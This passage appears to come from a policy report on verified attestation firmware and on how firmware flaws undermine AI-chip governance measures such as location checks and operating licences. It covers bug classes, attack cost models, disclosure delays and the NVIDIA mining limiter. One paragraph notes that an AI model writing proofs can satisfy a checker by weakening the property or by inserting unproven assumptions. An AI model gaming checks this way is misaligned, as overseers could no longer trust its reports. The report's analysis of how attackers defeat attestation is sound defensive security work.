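Ramananandro and colleagues corrected the schemas for COSE and the DICE Protection Environment before generating any code. The published COSE schema differed from the standard's text in two places, one of which allowed two header fields to appear together when the text forbids it. In the DICE Protection Environment schema, a field could match either its own rule or a general rule for extensions.

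For COSE, the resulting theorem is that if the checking function returns a message, the signature on that message is valid for the given key. For the DICE Protection Environment, the theorem is that a successful signing request returns a correctly encoded signature over the bytes in the request. Caliptra implements this environment in separate code.

Parsing takes almost none of the running time in practice. Signing an 896-byte message with verified cryptography took 53.3 microseconds, of which 51.9 were spent computing the signature. The CBOR code was about twice as fast as two unverified libraries at looking up entries in a large table, but slower at writing large arrays.

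### Certificate chains

*ARMOR* (Debnath, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) was the first large attempt to verify code that checks a whole certificate chain. The team wrote it in Agda, another language with built-in proofs, in 12 person-months. They proved that the parser accepts a certificate if and only if it fits the format, that the chain builder finds all the valid chains and no others, and that most of the individual checks are correct. They did not combine these proofs into one theorem about the whole program.

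ARMOR needed 2.6 seconds and about a gigabyte of memory to accept a certificate chain, while OpenSSL needed 0.05 seconds and 7 megabytes. This makes ARMOR impractical for a web browser, but a regulator could tolerate it, since one processor core could check 100,000 chips in about three days. The bigger obstacle is that ARMOR verifies only RSA signatures, and many device certificates use elliptic curves.

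Verdict, a Rust certificate validator by Lin and colleagues, has the single theorem that ARMOR lacks: Verdict accepts a certificate if and only if there is a path from it to a trusted root in which the next certificate's key verifies each signature, no certificate appears twice, and the user's policy approves the path. The user writes this policy as a short list of rules, such as which certificates may act as CAs.

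This theorem would have ruled out the three wolfSSL chain flaws of 2026 because it requires a valid signature at every step and a trusted root at the end.

Lin and colleagues wrote policies for Verdict that imitate Chrome, Firefox and OpenSSL, and ran them on more than 10 million real certificate chains. The Chrome and Firefox policies matched the browsers' results every time. The OpenSSL policy differed from OpenSSL on seven chains, because OpenSSL had missed a valid path. Verdict took about 0.17 milliseconds per chain, roughly as fast as Firefox and half as fast as Chrome. Adding it to Rustls, a TLS library, took 107 lines of code and slowed web requests by less than 0.3% on average.

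Both validators target web certificates. To use one for attestation, somebody would have to specify and verify the DICE extension that contains the measurements.

### Cryptography and bounded checking

DICE★ and the COSE code get their cryptography from HACL★, a verified library also written in F★ and compiled to C. For each algorithm, the developers proved that the C code computes the same result as a short mathematical definition, without memory errors or branches on secrets. Firefox and the Linux kernel include code from HACL★.

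Verified cryptography can be faster or slower than unverified code, depending on the operation. In the COSE tests, HACL★ checked a signature in 57 microseconds, compared with 97 for OpenSSL, but OpenSSL was faster at signing. Verdict ran about twice as fast when Lin and colleagues replaced its verified signature code with an optimised, unverified library.

CBMC, the tool that DMTF uses on libspdm, works on existing C code. It turns a function into a logical formula that has a solution only if some input breaks a rule, for example by writing outside a buffer. A solver then searches for a solution. To keep the formula finite, CBMC unrolls each loop a fixed number of times. If a loop copies data one byte at a time into a 256-byte buffer and the limit is 16 rounds, the search would miss an overflow at the 257th byte. CBMC can also check whether the loop could ever exceed the limit. If it could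 not, and the solver finds no solution, the search amounts to a proof that the function never breaks the rule.

DMTF lists CBMC under "formal verification" without saying which functions it checked, against which rules or within what limits, so it is largely unclear how much of libspdm it covered. Amazon has used CBMC more ambitiously, to prove memory safety for boot code in its data centres, but according to Tao and colleagues that code only finds, loads and starts the next stage, without measuring or authenticating anything.

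The table compares the size of the four projects that report it.

| Project | Tool | Lines of code and proof | Time to check the proofs | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE★ | F★ | 24,774, which produce 5,256 lines of C | 12 minutes | One test microcontroller |
| CBOR library | F★ | 32,000 | 10 minutes | Part of the EverParse project |
| Schema tool | F★ | 29,000 | 30 minutes | COSE and DICE prototypes |
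| Verdict | Verus, for Rust | 13,000 | 57 seconds | Trial in Rustls |

### Assumptions behind the proofs

Every proof depends on the tools that check it and translate the verified code. For DICE★, these are the F★ checker, its solver, the translator to C and the C compiler. The guarantee against timing leaks covers only the C source, because an ordinary compiler may add a branch on a secret during optimisation.

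The proof also depends on the hardware behaving correctly. Tao and colleagues consider an attacker who can tamper with the device's pins and flash memory, but they exclude speculative execution and voltage and clock faults, which a hostile owner can attempt repeatedly. The proof also assumes that memory changes only when the program writes to it. In the Caliptra flaw of 2026, another processor changed the firmware after the check, so code with that race condition could have passed a proof of this type.

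The code that connects the verified part to the chip is unverified. On the test microcontroller, this bootloader and hardware interface come to 38 lines of assembly and 815 lines of C, compared with 205 lines of C in the verified first stage. One interface function is supposed to switch off access to the device secret, but on this chip it is empty because the bootloader does the job later by leaving a protected mode. The proof assumes that the function worked. This is a reasonable design, but only a person who read both pieces of code could confirm that it is safe.

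Unverified code of this type has caused failures. In 2025, libcrux, the verified library behind Verdict's signature checks, turned out to compute wrong SHA-3 hashes on some Arm processors. The error was in an unverified substitute for an instruction that those processors lack. Debnath and colleagues tried a verified library for the arithmetic in RSA, but it did not work for some inputs, so they used an ordinary Python library.

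Finally, the specification can be wrong, in which case the proof guarantees the wrong behaviour. ARMOR rejected five real certificate chains because Debnath and colleagues had misstated a rule about revocation lists. They discovered this by comparing ARMOR with 11 ordinary libraries, so verified code still needs differential testing. The standard was also hard to specify because it is inconsistent, requiring a certificate's serial number to be positive in one place and allowing zero in another.

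### Would a proof have caught the known flaws?

For the TPM overwrite of 2023, almost any of these tools would have been enough. The code checked that

length ≤ size of the parameter area

but the write is safe only if

2 + length ≤ size of the parameter area

The second statement does not follow from the first, so a proof attempt would have failed at that line, and CBMC could have produced a counterexample. These tools routinely check memory accesses, so nobody would have needed to think of a special property. However, the developer would have had to give the tool the size of the parameter area rather than the size of the whole command buffer.

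The stale Name of 2026 is harder, because every memory access is valid. The property that excludes it is:

if the TPM vouches for the object in a slot, the slot holds a key and the TPM has its private part

The standard already specified an empty Name for a hash context, so an attempt to prove that the code matched the standard's text would have exposed the leftover Name. But the TPM's reference code is also part of the published specification, and a vendor could have proved that its TPM behaved exactly like that code without removing the flaw.

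The SPDM mode switch needs a different kind of proof again. The missing rule is:

if the responder accepts PSK_FINISH, the session began with PSK_EXCHANGE

Version 1.2.1 of the standard did not contain that rule, so libspdm could have implemented the standard perfectly and still had the flaw. Only a proof about the protocol could show that the rule was necessary. A regulator would also want a proof about the code, which can show that a given responder follows the rule once it is in the standard.

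HACL★ forbids branching on secrets, which would have caught the 2026 timing leak in RSA decryption, where the TPM stopped early if the first decrypted byte was wrong. A developer could still have passed the check by marking that byte as public, but the marking would have been explicit and visible to a reviewer.

### What AI changes about the cost

Verification has been rare in firmware mainly because people had to write the proofs. DICE★ needed nearly five lines of F★ for each line of C, and few firmware engineers know languages like F★. In a talk on DICE, Mihalcea asked whether current tools could produce verified code that remains readable and maintainable. Maintainability matters because a change to the firmware may break its proof.

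AI systems have made proofs much easier to write. In 2024 AutoVerus, a research system that used GPT-4o, completed more than 90% of 150 proof tasks in Verus, the tool used to verify Verdict. The tasks involved short, textbook-like functions, and AutoVerus solved over half of them in less than 30 seconds or with at most three calls to the model. VeruSAGE, a harder benchmark released in December 2025, has 849 tasks from eight verified Rust systems. The best combination of model and tools completed over 80% of them. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the share is probably higher now.

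AI is suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects incorrect proofs regardless of the model's confidence. Fast checking also helps. Lin and colleagues valued Verus because they could quickly see when an attempt had failed and try again, and a model can repeat this process thousands of times.

The people in charge still have to check that the AI proved the right thing. A model can satisfy the checker by weakening the property or by telling the tool to assume something without proof. Reviewers can search for such assumptions automatically, but they have to read the property themselves, which is feasible when it is short. A simplified version of Verdict's main specification fits in 29 lines, though a reader also has to trust the policy and the definition of the certificate format.

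In both benchmarks, people had already written the code and its specification, and the AI only supplied the proof. The results therefore do not measure the effort of deciding what a TPM or an SPDM responder should guarantee, and there seems to be no published figure for verifying either one with AI. Since the effort needed for proofs is falling faster than the effort needed for specifications, chip makers should probably start with ROM code, because the specification for DICE's first stage is short and a mistake there cannot be fixed after the chip is made.

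### No complete stack

No public project seems to have verified a complete attestation stack, from the chip's ROM to the verifier's decision. Verified versions exist for key derivation, certificate writing, message parsing, chain checking and much of the cryptography, and there is a proof for the SPDM protocol. *PA-Boot* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) adds a verified protocol by which the processors in a multiprocessor machine authenticate each other at boot, to defend against hardware tampering. The gaps include a full TPM, a complete SPDM responder and the code that loads and updates firmware on a real accelerator.

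The existing parts also have not been proved to work together. DICE★ writes certificates that match a definition in F★, and Verdict reads certificates that match a definition in Verus. Nobody has proved that the two definitions agree, so ordinary testing is the only evidence that Verdict will correctly read what DICE★ writes.

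## Which bugs break which chip governance guarantees

No chip maker can yet offer a regulator a fully verified attestation stack, so any scheme that starts in the next few years will run on code with bugs. How much harm a bug does depends on what the scheme requires the chip to do. Some proposals need the chip only to prove a fact to somebody else, while others need it to disable itself.

### What the proposals ask of a chip

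*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would let an owner prove, without revealing sensitive data, how much computation a training run used. It would also block the chip unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required one, it had an operating licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically.

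CNAS expects the firmware to have flaws, and says the module would force users to install the fixed version. That works for bugs in the firmware that the module checks, but a bug in the module itself could let an owner skip the check. CNAS also accepts that companies do not typically design commercial versions of these features to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to add adequate hardware security, and recommends a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in today's AI chips.

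RAND, another US research organisation, calls such features hardware-enabled governance mechanisms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which has a RAND co-author, describes mechanisms that report a device's location or limit how many accelerators an owner can connect. The connection limit would be hard to check today because B300 customers cannot get attested evidence of how the switches between their GPUs are set up.

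*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes FlexHEG, which would add a "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world. This processor could read all data passing between them, and its firmware could enforce rules about what the AI chip does. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both the processor and the chip. If somebody tried to open it, the device would wipe its secrets, including the key that signs its claims, and could blow fuses to permanently disable the AI chip.

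A malformed message arrives over the normal connection, so the enclosure would not stop it and no alarm would go off. A parsing bug in the guarantee processor could therefore give an owner control without a physical attack. Ideally, the processor would be open source so that outsiders could look for such bugs. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list firmware changes as one option alongside new and retrofitted hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that some chips may fall to an attacker. They argue that a few compromised chips would allow only a few violations, because large-scale rule-breaking requires many.

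*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a physical attack on a single point of failure could defeat an off-switch in firmware, the quickest kind to deploy. It proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip, each checking separately for an up-to-date authorisation. An attacker with a probe would have far more work to do, but a logic bug in the block's design would be present in every block.

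### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's software

The US Chip Security Act, the proposal closest to becoming law, would require much less. Exporters of advanced AI chips would have to use some mechanism for detecting diversion to forbidden countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

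In July, lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, a move that Beijing denounced (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, publicly backed the measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, citing Politico). The plan needed only his approval by then, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. As of 4 December, the Act was not yet law and the final text of the defence bill had not appeared.

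The most detailed recent version is the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the Act's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, submitted in June. It allows on-site audits, periodic confirmation by a reliable company that it can account for all the chips, or location checks that use software or firmware. It does not direct the government to require a kill switch, or hardware changes for location checks. Those checks would therefore probably run on the firmware of existing chip designs, and a chip that failed one would keep computing.

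The June text also excludes CPUs and network switch chips, though a regulator may need evidence from both to interpret a GPU's report.

A change that made a reporting requirement optional could keep firmware flaws hidden. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's March version, which called for a final rule that "includes a reporting requirement" for failed checks and for evidence of tampering or spoofing. The June version says the rule "may include" one.

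In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA would not elaborate on whether the software could prevent smuggling. A monitoring tool for customers mainly helps honest ones, since a smuggler can presumably leave it switched off. Representative Bill Foster recounts that NVIDIA's staff said privately that the company could implement the Act's tracking measures, which its industry association had called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU.

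### How a timed location check works

In a ping-based location check, a trusted server sends a chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds:

maximum distance = 200 km/ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

An owner can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore describes these timing checks as harder to spoof than GPS, although they are much less precise. They depend on the chip's key staying in the chip. If the owner copies the key to a computer near the server, that computer can answer while the chip is on another continent.

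### Seven kinds of bug against six guarantees

The tables below show what a hostile owner gains from each kind of bug on its own. They assume that the manufacturer's signing keys are secret, the chip or the verifier detects old firmware, the regulator uses a timed location check, and the chip's firmware enforces its licence and keeps its usage log.

In an attestation forgery, the owner has a certified key that was never in the chip, and the chip works normally. In a signature-check bypass, the chip runs firmware that its manufacturer did not sign, but the chip still measures that firmware correctly. "Further step" means that the guarantee fails only if the owner also carries out the step described in the cell.

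| Bug | Device identity | Firmware integrity and version | Secrecy of device keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation forgery | Fails: another computer can answer as a genuine chip | Fails: the owner can sign any measurements | Holds: the chip's real keys stay inside it |
| Code execution in the root of trust | Further step: copy the key, since the genuine chip still does the signing | Fails: the running code is not the code that the chip measured | Further step: find a key that the hardware lets the code read |
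| Key leakage | Fails: any computer with the key can answer as the chip | Fails: the owner can sign any measurements | Fails: the key is already out |
| Signature-check bypass | Further step: get the genuine identity key to the altered firmware | Further step: hide the altered measurement | Further step: find a key that earlier code has not erased |
| Debug unlock | Further step: read the key through the port | Further step: hide the open port from the verifier | Further step: find a readable key in memory |
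| Verifier parsing flaw | Fails: the owner can invent chips | Fails: an invented chip can report any firmware | Holds: the flaw is outside the chip |
| Crash | Holds: a silent chip proves nothing | Holds: the chip has to pass its boot checks again | Holds: stopping the chip reveals no key |

| Bug | Location | Usage limits or licences | Truthful usage records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation forgery | Fails: a computer in the approved place answers instead | Further step: trick the issuer into renewing a licence, because the chip still enforces it | Fails: the owner can sign invented records |
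| Code execution in the root of trust | Further step: copy the key to the approved place, because no code can beat the speed of light | Fails: the code can skip the licence check | Fails: the code can change the log before the chip signs it |
| Key leakage | Fails: the copied key answers from the approved place | Further step: use the key to deceive the licence issuer | Fails: the owner can sign invented records |
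| Signature-check bypass | Further step: copy the key to the approved place | Fails: the altered firmware can omit the check | Further step: hide the altered measurement that accompanies the false log |
| Debug unlock | Further step: copy the key to the approved place | Fails: the owner can change the result of the check in memory | Further step: hide the open port |
| Verifier parsing flaw | Fails: an invented chip answers from the approved place | Further step: use an invented chip to deceive the licence issuer | Fails: the verifier accepts an invented chip's records |
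| Crash | Holds, if the regulator treats silence as a failed check | Further step: keep the accelerator computing without its root of trust | Further step: keep it computing, so that the work goes unrecorded |

A forged attestation deceives the regulator but doesn't change the chip, so a licence check inside the chip still works. Altered firmware can ignore the licence immediately, even if the regulator can detect the change from the firmware's measurement at the next attestation. The Chip Security Act relies on proof, so it mostly needs keys that stay secret and a verifier that reads certificates correctly. Foster's operating licence would depend more on firmware that the owner cannot change.

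A licence scheme would also make crashes matter. If an accelerator kept computing after its security processor stopped, an ordinary null pointer error could remove the limit. The designer can make the accelerator stop too, but then the same error interrupts honest customers' work.

### Case 1: a server that is somewhere else

Suppose a regulator has registered 100 servers at an approved site and checks each one through its TPM. All the TPMs have the stale-Name flaw, CVE-2026-6726, and the owner exploits it once per TPM to get a certificate for an attestation key (AK) that is really on an ordinary computer. The owner then ships the servers abroad and leaves the ordinary computers behind.

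The regulator's next check passes even though the guarantees of device identity, firmware integrity and location have all failed. The regulator receives 100 prompt replies from the approved site, each with a valid certificate and the expected measurements. No TPM has leaked a key or run altered code.

A limit of one certificate per endorsement key (EK) would not expose this owner, because the owner has used each TPM to vouch for only one false key. The limit would help against someone with one vulnerable TPM who claimed to have 100 servers. The Trusted Computing Group's comparison of a key's Name with its qualified name is the better defence, unless the owner can bypass it with the RSA timing leak.

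The false keys also authenticate only the servers, not the GPUs inside them. Each H100 signs with its own key, so a regulator that also sent the timed challenge to the GPUs would notice that they were missing. If it collected GPU reports without timing them, the owner could forward the challenges to the GPUs abroad and attach their genuine replies to the false servers. A regulator that wants to locate accelerators should therefore send timed challenges to the accelerators themselves.

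### Case 2: altered firmware with a clean measurement

Suppose a regulator relies on Caliptra's firmware to enforce an operating licence. The chip has ROM version 2.1.0, and the owner controls the firmware of its second microcontroller, the MCU. The owner uses CVE-2026-11835 to change Caliptra's firmware after the ROM code has verified it but before it loads. The altered firmware does not enforce the licence and writes a false usage log.

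The tables list this as a signature-check bypass in which the same bug also provides the further step of hiding the measurement. The regulator sends a fresh nonce and receives a valid signature, a valid certificate chain and the digest of the genuine firmware. Unlike the TPM case, where the two matching names reveal the false statement, nothing in this reply shows that it is false, because a chip running the genuine firmware would have sent the same reply.

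The genuine chip still responds when its firmware has been altered, so the device identity check still works. The location check also works unless the altered firmware can read out the key.

To catch this owner, the regulator needs information from outside the reply. It could refuse all chips with ROM 2.1.0 or 2.1.1, if manufacturers disclose which products use those versions. It could require approved MCU firmware, since the attack starts there, but CVE-2026-5818 lets an owner bypass Caliptra's check on that firmware in some versions. It could also compare the usage log with an electricity meter outside the owner's control. CNAS's forced updates would not help, because the error is in ROM.

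The severity scores for these two flaws differ in whether they count the harm of deceiving a verifier. The Trusted Computing Group's CVSS 4.0 score for the stale Name includes high impact on systems beyond the TPM, while the Caliptra project's score, which NVD reproduces, includes no impact beyond the vulnerable chip. For a regulator, the verifier's mistake is the main harm, so Caliptra's score of 5.6 is too low.

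### The cost of attacking 10,000 chips

Aarne and Petrie's argument about large-scale cheating depends on how an attack's cost grows with the number of chips. No one seems to have published what it costs to attack current AI accelerators one at a time, so all the prices in this calculation are invented for illustration.

Suppose that a physical attack needs a $500,000 laboratory. Each chip then takes $3,500 of labour, and the attack destroys one $30,000 chip in 20, which adds an average of $1,500 per chip:

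physical attack = $500,000 + 10,000 × $5,000 = $50.5 million

Suppose also that a software flaw costs $2 million to find and turn into a working tool, and $10 to use on each chip:

software flaw = $2,000,000 + 10,000 × $10 = $2.1 million

Exploiting the software flaw can be 24 times cheaper than the physical attack, but the physical attack costs less for fewer than about 300 chips. A smuggler with one rack might therefore choose the physical attack, and a company with a data centre the software one.

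Defences change the totals:

| Attack | Defence | Cost for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Physical theft of a key | None: all the chips share one key | $0.505 million |
| Physical theft of a key | Unique keys, but the verifier does not count how often it sees each one | $0.505 million |
| Physical theft of keys | Unique keys, and the verifier accepts each for one registered chip | $50.5 million |
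| Software flaw used on every chip | The same unique keys and count | $2.1 million |
| Software flaws over four years | The verifier rejects the vulnerable firmware after six months, eight times | $16.8 million |

Unique keys make a physical attack 100 times more expensive, but only if the verifier also detects when one key is being used to sign for many chips. A rate check can also flag a key that signs responses more often than one chip should. Neither measure protects against altered firmware that runs on each chip and signs with that chip's own key.

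Fixing flaws forces the attacker to keep buying new ones. At these prices, 24 flaws over four years would cost about as much as the physical attack, so the verifier would have to reject a new flaw every two months to make exploiting flaws as expensive. If AI cut the cost of finding each flaw to $200,000, the verifier would have to reject one about every nine days. But it can only reject flaws that someone has reported to it.

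For some bugs, a test in the verifier can be much more useful than a patch. Comparing names would defeat the stale-Name attack on all 10,000 machines and require only some server code. No equivalent test exists for the Caliptra flaw.

### Whether imperfect chips are useful

The argument for imperfect chips is that the present system works poorly. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tells Tavenner that enforcement can't stop all smuggling and should aim to disrupt the large rings. Location checks would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs.

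Feldgoise and colleagues judged five groups of methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks passed. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. They still recommend inspections as a supplement and acknowledge that ping-based checks have serious limitations.

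A modest number of inspections can expose cheating on a large scale. If an owner has altered 500 of 10,000 chips, and an inspector examines 60 at random and recognises any altered one:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If the owner has altered only 10 chips, the chance is about 6%. This fits Aarne and Petrie's view that a scheme can tolerate a few compromised chips. An owner who wants to cheat with thousands of chips has to get past the firmware, the verifier's tests, the location check and the inspector, and keep doing so after every update.

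Inspecting chips is harder than the formula suggests. Tamper-evident seals, which CNAS proposes as an early step, show that somebody has opened a chip but not that somebody has exploited its firmware, so inspectors would need their own way to read what a chip is running. Rehman adds that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, since owners could otherwise move chips beforehand. The Act requires only "periodic" inspections. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to create work for ten more government employees, on regulations, licence applications, unlicensed exporters and reports, but does not mention inspectors.

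The opposing argument is that none of these safeguards will stop a state that has the chips, because it can destroy hundreds of them to perfect an attack, keep a flaw secret for years and refuse to admit inspectors. Even the expensive attack in the example adds only about 17% to the price of a $30,000 chip. Chuang and colleagues attacked an actual Intel server with less than $1,000 of equipment.

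Under the June text, a state might be able to keep using smuggled chips without any attack, by disconnecting them from the internet, because nothing in the text makes them stop working. Once the chips stopped reporting, the regulator would know they had probably been diverted, which would help it catch the reseller but not recover the chips. An operating licence could make the chips stop working, but altered firmware breaks that guarantee more directly than any other.

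Part of this disagreement is about who the opponent is. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A company that cheats covertly could lose customers and export licences, and its staff might talk, so even a moderate chance of discovery can deter it. An openly hostile state has little to fear from discovery, so protection depends on the chip's own resistance to attack. The public evidence supports relying on imperfect chips fairly well in the covert setting, but there is no good evidence that any current accelerator would withstand attack in the open one.

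Better evidence would come from a team with an unlimited supply of protected accelerators that measured the cost of defeating each one, including the chips it ruined. If the cost stayed close to the price of a new chip, the protection would be worth having even against a state. If it fell to a few per cent of that price, possession of the chips would be enough to defeat the protection. The June text calls for a government estimate of what it would cost to circumvent the mechanisms "at-scale". The first estimate would be due two years after the Act becomes law, probably around the end of 2028, and the government could put it in a classified annex. CNAS's public prize could produce some answers sooner.

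A regulator could test its own system by hiding altered chips among unaltered ones and counting how many its verifiers and inspectors find. Once location checks are in use, the most informative measure will be the number of chips found in a forbidden country after passing every check.

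## Finding and fixing bugs when the chip's owner is the adversary

A verifier can refuse vulnerable firmware only after somebody reports the flaw. Researchers usually do this through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the vendor privately and both stay silent until the vendor has a fix ready. According to Intel, nearly the whole technology industry works this way. DMTF adds an embargo between the fix and the announcement so that companies can update their products. It usually makes the embargo longer for firmware than for software.

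Keeping a flaw secret until a fix exists protects owners who are potential victims. An early announcement would help criminals attack machines that nobody can repair yet, and these owners have good reason to install the fix once it exists. A hostile owner wants the flaw to stay open, so secrecy mainly keeps the verifier from learning about it.

### From the first report to a repaired machine

| | TPM memory errors, 2023 | SPDM mode switch, 2023 | TPM forgery flaws, 2026 |
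|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 24 November 2022 | About early March 2023 | Not public; vendors heard from 20 April 2026 |
| First known fix | 1 December 2022, in Chromium OS | 2 May 2023, in libspdm | 8 May 2026, from AMD to computer makers |
| Publication | 28 February 2023 | 8 May 2023 | 11 August 2026 |
| Report to publication | 96 days | About two months | At least 113 days |

The 2023 TPM embargo leaked almost at once. Google put its fix into Chromium OS's public code a week after Quarkslab sent its first reports. On 5 December, three days after Quarkslab noticed that CERT/CC had widened access to the report, the flaws were visible in a Chinese Linux distribution's public issue tracker. The distribution hid the entries a day later. Quarkslab argued that the flaws were now public knowledge, but Google, after talking to CERT/CC and the Trusted Computing Group, held that its code change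 did not break the embargo. The disclosure date stayed at 28 February. For 89 days, anyone watching the Chromium OS repository could study the fix, while people who ran verifiers and relied on the advisory had no notice of the flaws.

A similar gap occurred in 2026, when AMD sent the first corrected firmware to computer makers 95 days before the announcement. Those computer makers may have included AI companies that design their own servers.

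For SPDM, DMTF fixed only the newest branch of libspdm. OSV's *CVE-2023-31127* (2023) lists the older branches as affected but unmaintained, so a company that had built a product on one had to switch to the newest branch or adapt the fix on its own. There seems to be no public record of when any of these products got the fix.

After a vulnerability is announced, owners often still have to wait for the fix. Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT10-11 Guidance* (2026) explains that a TPM update needs firmware from the TPM's vendor and an update program from the computer's maker, and that both companies produce these too rarely for a large rollout to go smoothly. Lenovo was still changing the product list in *Nuvoton TPM Denial of Service Vulnerability* on 3 August 2023, 156 days after publication. Owners of four small server models had to arrange a service call. Many of the other servers on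 the list were safe only because Lenovo had shipped them in a mode for the older TPM 1.2 standard.

Other flaws took longer:

- The Trusted Computing Group announced the TPM out-of-bounds read in June 2025. Dell's *DSA-2024-324* dates the update for PCs with Nuvoton TPMs to 6 and 7 May 2026, about eleven months later.
- Infineon's weak RSA keys became public in October 2017. Lenovo's *RSA Keys Generated by Infineon TPMs are Insecure* reached its 22nd revision a year later, with new fix information for one tablet. Lenovo had marked revision 19 "Final".
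- AMD needed about two years to fix a 2023 report about access to its security processor's cryptographic hardware, according to heise online's *AMD plugs security leaks in crypto coprocessor and TPM*.

All these dates record when an update became available. Owners install it later, or never.

### What a hostile owner does instead

A vendor normally learns of some bugs from customers, but a hostile owner who finds a bug they can exploit won't report it. That owner also declines updates, and can give plausible reasons for doing so. Updates interrupt work, can break software, and sometimes take a certified chip out of certification, as Nuvoton's 2023 fix did. A verifier therefore can't treat a late update as evidence of cheating.

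An adversarial owner wants to read firmware updates because comparing the old and new versions shows which functions changed, which narrows the search for the patched flaw. In 2008, David Brumley and colleagues built a system that automatically generated exploits from the patches for five Microsoft programs, often within minutes.

A patch can also reveal a flaw that the vendor cannot fix. In 2018 a researcher known as axi0mX noticed that a test version of iOS fixed a use-after-free bug in the iPhone's start-up code. The same bug was in the boot ROM of every iPhone from the 4S to the X, where Apple could not change it. The resulting exploit, checkm8, became public in September 2019. A chip maker that finds a bug in replaceable firmware should therefore check the ROM for the same code before it releases the patch. Encrypting updates makes it harder to compare firmware versions, as it did for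 Quarkslab with TPM firmware, but the protection ends once an owner can read the decrypted code inside one chip.

The owner can also buy flaws. Vendors pay bounties to researchers who report bugs, and exploit brokers such as Zerodium, Crowdfense and Operation Zero buy working attacks for resale, mostly to governments. These are some payments and the buyers' own advertised maximums:

| Buyer and year | Target | Price |
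|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | The two TPM memory errors | $20,000 paid |
| Google, 2022 | Code execution and key theft on Titan M | $75,000 paid |
| Intel, from 2018 | The most serious hardware and firmware flaws | Up to $100,000 |
| Apple, 2025 | An attack as capable as commercial spyware | Up to $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses |
| Zerodium, 2019 | Android phones, with no action by the user | Up to $2.5 million |
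| Crowdfense, 2024 | iPhones, with no action by the user | $5 million to $7 million |
| Operation Zero, 2023 | iPhones and Android phones | Up to $20 million |

No broker seems to advertise a price for a flaw in the root of trust of an AI accelerator. Such a flaw would probably cost less than a phone exploit, because the phone exploits that brokers price work remotely on a stranger's device, while a hostile owner can open the server and restart the chip as often as necessary.

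The owner may be willing to pay a lot for a flaw. At $30,000 each, 10,000 chips cost $300 million. If a flaw kept them running where a licence would otherwise stop them, paying Operation Zero's $20 million for it would add only about 7% to the bill.

### NVIDIA's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

The closest precedent is the limiter that NVIDIA put on its GeForce RTX 3060 graphics card, launched in February 2021. The limiter halved the speed at which the card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that miners would leave more cards for gamers. The card checked signatures on its boot firmware and drivers to stop people from removing the limiter.

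Within a month, NVIDIA accidentally removed most of the RTX 3060's mining limiter. Smith (2021) reports in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that a test driver included internal development code that switched the limiter off in some configurations. The card accepted the driver because NVIDIA had signed it. NVIDIA withdrew the download, but copies had spread and the driver had no expiry date. Some checks still worked, including one on the width of the card's connection to the computer. The driver also ran only on Windows, while large miners preferred Linux.

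An unrestricted card earned about $5 a day in profit, by Smith's estimate. Halving its speed cost the owner at least half of that, since the card still used electricity. For 10,000 cards at those prices:

10,000 × $2.50 × 365 ≈ $9 million a year

NVIDIA's repair covered only cards shipped from mid-May 2021, which would not run with the old driver, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*. Miners then attacked the limiter itself. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* describes how one program recovered 70% of full speed and another used the remaining 30% to mine a second currency. About a year after the limited cards launched, the mining company NiceHash restored full speed on most of them. It did not publish its method, presumably to hinder a fix, according to Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash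 announces 100% LHR unlock*. Two models had a third version of the limiter, and TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* reports that NiceHash had mostly defeated that too by 19 May 2022.

Others attacked the vendor. In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network, demanded that the company remove the limiter, and leaked two of its code-signing certificates. A regulator that relies on a chip maker's signatures therefore depends on the security of the company's internal systems as well as its chips.

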